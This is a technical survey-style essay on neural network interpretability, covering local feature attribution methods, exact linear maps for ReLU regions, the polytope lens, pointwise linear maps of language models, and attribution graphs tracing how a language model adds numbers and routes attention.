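At (0.9, 0.8), the small network has a gradient of 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives −0.16 and 1.46, while SHAP gives 0.2 and 1.1. Both pairs add up to the output of 1.3, but x₁ lowers the output according to Integrated Gradients and raises it according to SHAP. For more than half of the path from (0, 0), the first hidden unit is zero, so x₁ acts only through the second unit, which lowers the output. Changing the reference to (0.5, 0.5) changes the SHAP values to 0.55 and 0.75.

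Such choices explain much of the disagreement between methods. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They ask researchers to report the reference, the samples and the meaning of an "absent" variable along with the result. The fitted function need not be linear. Fossemò and colleagues, for example, fit short logic programs to their networks.

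### One framework and its limit

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight popular methods, including LIME and the gradient methods, solve the same problem:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

Here x₀ is the input to explain, and ξ is random noise that turns it into an altered copy. The distribution Z defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. In all eight methods g is linear, so they differ only in Z and ℓ:

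| Method | Altered copies of x₀ | What the fit tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Some variables switched off, more weight on close copies | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Some variables switched off, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise of vanishing size | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |

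KernelSHAP is the regression version of SHAP, and C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous data.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this framework. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G can achieve over all inputs. Then however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst loss is at least d. This is because every model in G has a loss of at least d on some input, so its worst loss is at least d in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

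In the small network with x₂ = 0.8, the line x₁ + 0.4 is exact for every x₁ from 0.8 to 1, but at x₁ = 0.2 it gives 0.6 where the network gives 0. Even the best line for the whole range from 0 to 1, 1.5x₁ − 0.15, is wrong by 0.15 in places, so d is 0.15 if the loss is the absolute error.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. It also doesn't favour global surrogates over local ones, since a single surrogate fitted to all inputs has a loss of at least d somewhere too. The theorem does imply that nobody can say which explanation is best without first naming the neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that a single local explanation reveals nothing about a complex function without added assumptions about the function's simplicity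 or stability.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects comparisons between methods. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network trained on life-expectancy data, then altered the variables that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the output. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced variables with zeros, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added Gaussian noise. Each group did best when the changes resembled its own samples.

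### What counts as close to a sentence

With text, even what counts as a small change is unclear. LIME usually deletes words, which can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and we may learn little about the original from how a classifier trained on ordinary sentences responds to such fragments. Mihaila and colleagues instead have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fill the gaps, leaving the remaining words unchanged and writing one fluent sentence for each pattern of gaps. Half of the sentences should keep the classifier's label and half should change it. Twenty sentences per explanation were enough, whereas the original LIME experiments used thousands of samples.

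They explained small BERT text classifiers and scored each method by the chance that it ranked a word people had marked as important above an unmarked one. Random ranking gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.68 on film reviews, 34 percent higher than LIME and slightly higher than Integrated Gradients. On ungrammatical sentences it scored 0.60, the best result but not far above chance. The score measures agreement with people, whose marks don't show which words the classifier used. A faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on irrelevant words would therefore score low.

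When a language model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, users may want to know which parts of the supplied text led to it. *ContextCite* (2024) treats each part of the context as a variable. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), ContextCite removes random sets of parts, measures how the probability of the original response changes, and fits a Lasso model whose weights are the attributions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to tokens. The surrogate predicts log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model can output any value, and log-odds, unlike probabilities, are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. Because a response often relies on only a few parts of the context, the fit can work with fewer queries than there are parts.

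*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as the variables in LIME, because deleting single tokens damages the syntax. This also reduces the number of variables, which matters a great deal for Shapley values because even twenty sentences have more than a million subsets. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that repeating queries reduces the noise from a model's random word choices, and that storing the answers saves time and preserves the Shapley properties. It also notes that each query to a reasoning model takes a lot of computation. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which uses Shapley values to explain language models' predictions on financial text, also lists computation as a notable limitation.

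*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) makes far fewer calls to a closed model by taking its answer as fixed and using a smaller open model to compute how that answer's probability depends on the words in the prompt. The attributions describe the smaller model, so they explain the closed one only if both models rely on the same words.

### Building a global picture from local ones

A user who wants to judge a whole model could read many local explanations, but has limited time. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose a few representative ones. They arrange the coefficients in a table W with one row per input and one column per variable, and give variable j the importance

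Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the variables that appear in at least one of them. Adding the explanation that raises this total most at each step guarantees at least 63 percent of the best possible total.

People can learn a lot from a handful of explanations. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME explained each prediction separately, so the students had to recognise for themselves that the highlighted patches in different photos all showed snow.

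Software can't easily make that comparison, because patch 12 in one photo is unrelated to patch 12 in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left this problem open for images and used the formula above only for text, where the same word can appear in many inputs. The rules from Anchors are easier to combine because each one includes the conditions under which it applies. On the re-arrest data, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8 percent of cases on average, while ten well-chosen ones covered about half.

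Others average the local results. *NormLime* (2019) first converts each coefficient into its relative importance within its own local model. Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each variable over a dataset and discard variables with low averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can discard a variable the function depends on. They construct a function that depends on two variables, with data on a ring, for which the SHAP value of the first variable is zero at every data point. SHAP mixes values from different data points, which creates combinations off the ring, and the function's values there can cancel the first variable's effect. Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values fixes the problem, because the average then includes those combinations.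 They prove that, with this change, a variable with a small average has little effect on the output.

Averaging also requires a number from one input to mean the same as a number from another. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent variables, a variable's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from its average, w(x − E[x]). With a weight of 3 and an average of 2, the value is 0 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 5, although the model treats the variable the same way in both cases. Han and colleagues find that for continuous data, LIME and KernelSHAP return the weight multiplied by the input, so their values also change with the input.

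In other cases the effect does change. "Not" raises the probability of a positive label in "This movie is not bad", but a reader who applied that coefficient to another review could get the sign wrong. Local explanations share a vocabulary of inputs, but the effect of each input can vary from one explanation to another.

A SHAP value can also reflect the model's behaviour in a different part of the input space. Suppose a lender's model scores salaried applicants by income alone and self-employed applicants by savings alone, half of the applicants are self-employed, and the variables are independent. A salaried applicant has savings 8 units above the average. SHAP gives savings a contribution of 2, because savings are added before employment status in half of the orders, when the average prediction still includes the rule for the self-employed. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of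 this result and argue that a local method shouldn't credit a variable that the model doesn't use for this applicant. A defender of SHAP could answer that it explains the difference between this prediction and the average over all applicants, which depends on both rules.

Their own method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each input becomes without a given variable, clusters inputs with similar losses, and uses each cluster's average as the explanation for all its members. In the lending example, the two kinds of applicant should end up in separate clusters. Comparisons within a cluster are then straightforward, but the analyst still has to choose the clustering method and the distance measure used to assign new inputs to clusters.

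## Exact linear maps for each region or input

A surrogate is usually only approximate, and its coefficients depend on the width of the neighbourhood. An analyst with access to the weights of a ReLU network can avoid both problems, because the weights determine an exact linear explanation of each output and the exact set of inputs for which that explanation holds.

Applying a ReLU amounts to multiplying a number by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Once an analyst knows which units are on for an input, every ReLU becomes a fixed multiplication, and the layers collapse into a single linear step. For one block, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

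f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The matrix W₂DW₁ is the Jacobian, whose entries give the change in each output per unit of change in each input. The second bracket is a constant. In a deeper network, the analyst makes the same substitution at every layer. The resulting matrix and constant are the same for all inputs that turn on the same units, and such a set of inputs is called a linear region.

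The small network has two units, which switch at the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂. The lines cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four regions:

| Units on | Inputs | f(x₁, x₂) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 | (2, 2) |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | x₁ + 3x₂ − 2 | (1, 3) |

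The effect of x₁ changes sign between regions. At (0.6, 0.2), only h₂ is on, and raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers the output from −0.4 to −0.5. At (0.9, 0.8), where both units are on, the same change raises the output from 1.3 to 1.4. Each explanation is exact in its own region, so a more accurate method would still find opposite signs at these two points.

Each hidden unit makes the same contribution to the gradient whenever it is on, while the effect of each input varies between regions. Unit h₁ contributes (2, 2) and h₂ contributes (−1, 1), so the gradient is (1, 3) when both are on. These two contributions are enough to work out all four explanations. This holds for any network with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks a unit's contribution also depends on which later units are on.

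### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this property into a method called OpenBox. The method explains networks that convert their final scores into probabilities, and within each region such a network is a linear classifier. The paper proves that every region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. For a fixed set of active units, each ReLU's input is a linear function of the network's input, so the condition for a unit to stay on or off is a linear inequality. Therefore, if two inputs turn on the same units, every point on the straight line between them does too.

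OpenBox runs the training inputs through the network one at a time and records which units are on. For each new combination of active units, it computes the linear classifier and stores it with the inequalities that define the region where that combination occurs. If a later input falls in a region that isn't on the list, the analyst adds it. The classifier's coefficients show how each variable affects the prediction, and the inequalities show why the input belongs to that region.

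Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on very small networks. One had 22 hidden units and classified points in a plane. Its units had about 4.2 million possible combinations of on and off, but only 266 occurred. Two other networks had ten hidden units each and classified small greyscale photos. The first learned to tell ankle boots from bags, and the second coats from pullovers. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, 78 occurred in the first network and 23 in the second.

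On 600 test images from each task, OpenBox reproduced the networks' probabilities exactly, as the mathematics guarantees. LIME's predictions were far off for the coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. The researchers also zeroed the pixels that each method ranked highest. The networks' predictions changed more when OpenBox had chosen the pixels, which suggests that its ranking was better.

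In the paper's title, "consistent" means that similar inputs get similar explanations. This is narrower than cross-input consistency because it concerns only inputs that are close together. About half of the images had the same OpenBox explanation as their nearest neighbour, because both images lay in the same region, and the rest had a different one. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were less alike than OpenBox's.

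The exact explanations were not always readable. For coats and pullovers, the coefficients formed a cluttered picture. Training the network with constraints that favoured sparse, non-negative weights made them much clearer and lowered test accuracy only from 86.8 to 86.7 percent. However, a single region of the constrained network contained 98 percent of the training images, so the network was an unusually easy case: a single linear classifier for nearly all of its data.

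### The number of regions

Larger networks can have far too many regions to list. Suppose a network has two inputs and one hidden layer, so that each hidden unit switches along a straight line. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second can cross the first and add two more, the third can add three, and so on. Ten lines produce at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions

Each region needs two slopes and a constant, so the full list of exact linear maps has up to 168 numbers, not counting the boundaries. That is more than four times the network's 40 parameters, which are 20 input weights, 10 constants inside the ReLUs and 10 output weights.

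The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. For n units in one layer and d input variables, the maximum number of regions is C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. With ten units and ten inputs, the maximum is 1,024.

*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a network with fewer linear regions than the maximum. The network's two units switch on or off along parallel lines, and the second can be on only when the first is, so there are three regions instead of four. But according to the theory the paper reviews, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. In trained networks the number of regions grows more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of units, but the exponent is the number of input variables, which can exceed 1,000 for images.

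They also examined networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Even in the simplest network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, nearly every image had its own region. An exact map from 784 pixels to ten digit scores has 7,850 numbers, counting the constants. Storing one for each image would take more than 500 million numbers, while the network has about 102,000 parameters. OpenBox would lose most of its advantage for neighbouring images in such a network, because few images would share an explanation. A user could still get an exact account of one prediction, but the full set of maps would be harder to study than the network.

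### Grouping similar regions

One response is to group regions whose linear maps are similar. Sattelberg and colleagues computed the map for every training image and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the maps for each digit score. For each test image, they replaced the exact map with the centre of the nearest group and checked whether the digit with the highest score was still correct. The percentages of correct answers for three of their networks were:

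| Groups per digit score | 128-unit network | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 97.0 | 89.8 |
| Original network | 96.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

Inception and ResNet are much deeper image classifiers. Inception did no better than guessing with one group per score but reached 96.6 percent accuracy with ten groups, so many of its regions must have similar maps. ResNet lost much more accuracy. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to how well a few maps can approximate a network.

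These figures measure agreement with the correct digits, not with the network. A grouped map could give the right digit while weighing the pixels quite differently from the network. The groups also can't replace the network, because the procedure needs it to compute each test image's map before finding the nearest group. Sattelberg and colleagues add that MNIST is a nearly linear problem, which may make grouping look easier than it usually is. Others have grouped or averaged Jacobians to build explanations that cover more inputs.

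### The polytope lens

An analyst can also group regions by which units are on. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this for a network's internal activations, as an alternative to treating every feature as a direction. They chose one layer and studied how the later layers divide its activations into polytopes.

Their main objection to directions is that the same direction can have different effects at different lengths. If direction alone determined the meaning, a longer activation should only mean more of the same thing. In the small network, if we treat the input as an activation, the vector (0.9, 0.8) gives an output of 1.3. Halving it to (0.45, 0.4) keeps the direction but turns h₁ off, and the output becomes −0.05. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, scaling up the activations for a photo of a cougar changed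 the predicted animal to a cheetah.

Black and colleagues suggest that the basic unit of meaning may instead be a group of nearby polytopes that transform activations in similar ways. They label each polytope with a spline code, a list with a 1 for each unit in later layers that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The codes of adjacent polytopes differ in only one place, so their linear maps should be similar unless that unit has unusually large weights. In the small network, switching on h₁ changes the gradient substantially, from (−1, 1) to (1, 3), but a single switch usually has a much smaller effect in a network with thousands of units.

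The researchers tested whether a region can have a single meaning even when directions have several. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and found that most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes also produced clusters with recognisable themes, although the codes don't directly record how strongly any unit is active. One cluster contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

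This evidence doesn't show that regions are better units than directions. The directions found with a standard method for splitting activations into parts were also largely single-meaning, even though individual neurons weren't. One reader pointed out that clusters with a common theme are unsurprising if a network gives similar inputs similar activations. The reader argued that showing that the different meanings of a single direction fall into separate polytopes would be stronger evidence.

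The same reader objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, even a randomly initialised one that has learned nothing, so their existence doesn't make them useful for understanding a trained network. On this view, directions can remain the basic units, and the nonlinear steps between layers turn meaningful directions into new meaningful ones.

A comparison with untrained networks partly answers the objection. If boundaries between polytopes reflect meaning, they should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues measured this density by counting the places where two images' spline codes differ and dividing by the distance between their activations. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between classes, and the difference grew in later layers. The untrained network lacked this pattern. Training therefore arranges the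 boundaries in a way that relates to the task, but the difference in density was small.

Another test gave mixed results. The researchers expected that lengthening or shrinking an activation would change the predicted class where the activation crossed many polytope boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation and zero. But when they lengthened activations, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. At best, the polytopes showed how short an activation can get before its direction loses its meaning.

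Even if each group of polytopes has a single meaning, it is unclear how to combine groups. If "duck" and "sunny day" are directions, a network can represent a duck on a sunny day by adding them. There is no equally simple way to add two groups of polytopes, and one group could stand for a combination of several features. Black and colleagues recognise that they have replaced directions valid everywhere with directions valid only locally, and write that they are "not sure" whether the gains justify this.

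### Freezing a language model on one input

Most current language models don't have exact linear regions, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs and their attention and normalisation steps are also nonlinear. Golden (2025) found in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that the computation for a single prompt can still be written as a linear map. Each nonlinear step has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input, so Golden computes A(x) for the prompt and then treats it as a constant.

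For example, the function Swish multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

At x = 2 the gate is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the gate gives the linear function 0.88x, which also equals 1.76 at x = 2. Normalisation divides an activation by a measure of its size, and Golden freezes the divisor. Attention computes weights that determine how much information each token receives from the others, and Golden freezes those weights too. The output vector y, from which the model predicts the next token, then becomes a sum with one matrix for each input token:

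y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the vector that represents token i at the start of the network, and Jᵢ is its matrix, which Golden calls a detached Jacobian. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only its own token's vector. The models' linear layers must have no added constants, a condition that many open-weight language models meet.

Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. At double precision, the sum reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, near the limit of that arithmetic. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also included a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ at single precision. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian, which also includes changes in the gates, by the input gave a result far from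 the output. In the Swish example, the true slope at x = 2 is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, while the actual output is 1.76.

Golden analyzed the matrices using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and ranks them by strength. Golden then matched each direction to the tokens with the most similar vectors. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most" after the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Some input directions corresponded to prompt words such as "bridge" and "Marin", while others had no clear connection to the prompt.

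A few pairs of directions accounted for most of the matrices' effect. Golden measured this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. If the strengths were 10, 2 and 1, the stable rank would be 105/100, or 1.05. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, so one pair accounted for nearly all of the total squared strength in the first token's matrix. Later tokens in the Qwen model had higher stable ranks.

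The same analysis works after each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions in early layers were unintelligible, but by layer 25 many corresponded to words about bridges. The predicted word, "only", became prominent in later layers. Some late directions also corresponded to words such as "Saddam" and "Kuwait", whose role in the prediction is hard to guess. These word lists suggest what a matrix might be doing, but they do not confirm it.

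### Exact in a region and exact at a point

Golden's maps and OpenBox's are both exact, but in different senses. An OpenBox map equals the network everywhere in its region, so it correctly predicts the effect of any change that stays inside the region. A frozen map is only certain to equal the network on the input from which the analyst computed it. The difference is visible in the Swish example, where the tangent is the line that matches both the value and the slope at x = 2:

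| x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x) | 0.73 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 2.86 |
| Frozen gate, 0.88x | 0.88 | 1.76 | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| Tangent, 1.09x − 0.42 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 1.87 | 2.85 |

When x rises from 2 to 2.1, Swish rises by 0.11, but the frozen map rises by only 0.09 because it leaves out the change in the gate. The tangent is more accurate for small changes, but it is also exact only at x = 2. For a positive input to a ReLU, the frozen map and the tangent are the same line, which is exact for all positive inputs.

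The tiny error in Golden's experiments therefore confirms that the software froze the model correctly, but it can't show that this matrix is a better explanation than others. For any nonzero input vector and any output vector, many matrices map the first to the second. Llama's blocks, for instance, multiply Swish(Wx) by a second term, Zx. Golden freezes the first term and lets the second vary. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish while letting Wx vary would give a different linear map with the same output for that input.

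The choice of what to freeze also determines which influences the map shows. A word may matter mainly because it changes the attention weight on another word. If the attention weights are frozen, the map includes the result of that change but doesn't attribute it to the word that caused it.

Golden called the maps "locally linear" in the earlier version but "pointwise linear" in the published paper, which states that they fail a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models, because real prompts consist of whole tokens and nobody needs to explain vectors that lie between words. But users also want to know what would happen if a prompt contained a different word, and they would have to run the model again and compute a new map to find out.

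In a small pilot, Golden took the map from a middle layer for the prompt "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's activations on unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The map evidently carried some information about the bridge to a new prompt. This shows that the map can change the model's behaviour, but not that it predicts what the model would do without interference.

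The maps are practical to compute for short prompts. Computing a full map for eight tokens took about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B, and a faster method finds only the strongest directions. For ReLU networks without bias terms, the ordinary Jacobian gives the exact map. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, has applied equivalent linear maps to models of gene expression and of the link between genes and traits.

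Golden proposes computing maps for many predictions and looking for patterns among them. Each token's matrix in Llama 3.2 3B has about 9.4 million entries, so an eight-token prompt produces about 75 million. An analyst can summarize the maps much more briefly by their strongest directions, and match these to tokens to get a common set of words for comparing prompts. But two directions labelled "bridge" in different maps may be different directions, or affect the output differently.

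## Methods that share some parts and localise others

Several recent methods keep some parts of an explanation the same for every input and compute the rest separately for each one. They try to combine the advantages of Golden's maps, which are exact on each prompt but hard to compare, with those of a sparse autoencoder's features, which are shared across prompts but can vary in their effects.

Attribution graphs use one dictionary of features for all prompts, but the connections between those features are specific to each prompt. The Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians from many prompts into a single map, which an analyst can apply to any activation. Under the linear centroids hypothesis, the analyst starts from the Jacobian for each input and looks for directions that recur across inputs.

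| Method | Same for every input | Computed for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Features, with their input and output directions | Active features, connections through attention, error terms |
| Jacobian lens | One averaged map per layer, one direction per word | The activation to which the analyst applies the map |
| Linear centroids | Directions found among the centroids | The Jacobian and its centroid |

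### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues start with a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer k read the activation there and add to the outputs of the blocks at that layer and all later ones. If a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the prediction for the block at layer ℓ is

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ W⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over every layer k up to ℓ

The matrices W hold the features' output directions, which are the same for all prompts. Replacing the outputs of the model's blocks with these predictions gives a more readable model, but errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer test model, even the replacement with the largest dictionary produced the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts.

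The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalisation steps, and the difference between each block's true output and the transcoder's prediction. They then hold the attention patterns and divisors fixed, and add the differences back as constants called error terms. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same outputs as the original model on that prompt.

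The error terms guarantee that the local replacement model gives the same output as the network, but it may compute that output by a different mechanism. For example, a transcoder might learn the function g = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁), introduced earlier, in place of the small network. On (0.9, 0.8), g gives 1.2 instead of 1.3, so the error term is 0.1. The local replacement model then gives exactly 1.3, the sum of 2.1 from its first unit, −0.9 from its second and 0.1 from the error term. The network computes 1.3 as 1.4 − 0.1.

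Freezing the attention patterns and divisors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph shows this effect as an edge from the source feature s to the target feature t:

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection:

w(s→t) = Σ eₜ · J(ℓ) dₛ(ℓ), summed over the layers ℓ from the source up to the target

The vector dₛ(ℓ) is what the source adds to layer ℓ per unit of activation, and eₜ is the target's input direction. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian from layer ℓ to the target. It leaves out the blocks and treats the other nonlinear steps as constants. The graph also has edges from the prompt's tokens and the error terms. All the edges into a feature add up to the number that determines whether and how strongly the feature is active.

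If two features are at the same token, part of this weight is their virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt. Connections between different tokens go through attention, so they vary between prompts. Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2, and its weight on a target would be 1.5 if one attention head gave the source's token all of its attention. If the head gives that token 0.6 of its attention, the edge is 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. In another prompt the head might give it only 0.1, and the edge would be 0.3, even though both features and the 1.5 are unchanged.

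A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it by keeping the features with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten features and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. They then group the remaining features by their role on that prompt. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completed the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group (NDAG). Three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts were active on that word. Only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit.

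This grouping makes some of the meaning local, even though the dictionary is shared. In a graph for a sentence about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the group for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The features are the same across prompts, but a group's label may describe only what its features do on one prompt.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

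A clear example of such a graph is the one for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. The graph contains several parallel paths, and separate features on the two numbers represent their last digits, exact values and rough sizes.

One path handles the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the numbers' sizes at low or moderate precision and activate features for sums near 92. Features for sums ending in 95 combine the two results, since 95 is the number close to 92 that ends in 5. Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers.

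Features for pairs of digits are necessary as an intermediate step because a single feature can't detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, such a feature's value would be a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore have the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. If the values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 were positive, at least one of the other two would be positive as well, so the feature would also be active on a sum that isn't 5.

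Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing a last-digit group suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, while reversing the size groups did not affect the last-digit path. When they reversed the "ends in 6" group, the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This match may be partly luck, because reversing the "ends in 9" group gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

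The researchers could also check what each feature does across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This is unusual, because for most features nobody can list every relevant input. Among features active on at least ten of those sums, most of the fixed connections made sense and formed a more general version of the 36 + 59 graph. In this narrow domain, the local explanation was an instance of a mechanism that covers many inputs.

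### Accuracy away from the prompt

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which estimates a function near a chosen point from the function's value and derivatives there. Both are accurate at the chosen point and become less accurate as the input moves away from it.

The comparison somewhat favours the replacement model. A Taylor approximation of first order or higher has the correct slope at its starting point by construction, as with the tangent to Swish in the previous section. The error terms in a local replacement model correct only the value, so whether its slopes are right depends on whether the transcoder learned the right mechanism. In the small example, g has a slope of 2 in x₁ at (0.9, 0.8), while the network has a slope of 1. If x₁ rises by 0.1, g with its error term rises from 1.3 to 1.5, but the network rises only to 1.4.

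To measure this, the researchers made the same changes to activations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers. In a separate test, they removed features from the original model and recorded how much other features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features affect each other, but much less reliable for effects many layers later.

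Sharing features across layers can hide steps in the computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features activate one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaces all of these with features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If this also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of the model's mechanism.

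### Why the model attends where it does

A graph built with frozen attention shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph attributed this completion to features on the earlier "Sally", which is correct but doesn't explain how the model picked out that word.

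Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head computes a score for each pair of tokens, and a higher score means more attention. The score depends on the activation at the token that receives information and on the activation at the token that supplies it. If sparse autoencoders write both activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

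score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢ · M vⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the receiving token, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the supplying token. M is a matrix of the head's weights. Apart from adjustments for normalisation and position, the number in brackets is fixed for each pair of features, and only the activations depend on the prompt.

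In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name attended partly to names in general and partly to the names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the features for aunts' and uncles' names in these heads' attention scores made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts.

In another example, attention heads do similar work on quite different prompts. Haiku says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attend to "banana" more when the stated colour fits, and "discordance heads", which attend to it more when the colour doesn't fit. They had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' scores changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 =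 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The researchers don't yet know how many kinds of claim these heads can check, and they generally expect a head to have other roles on other text.

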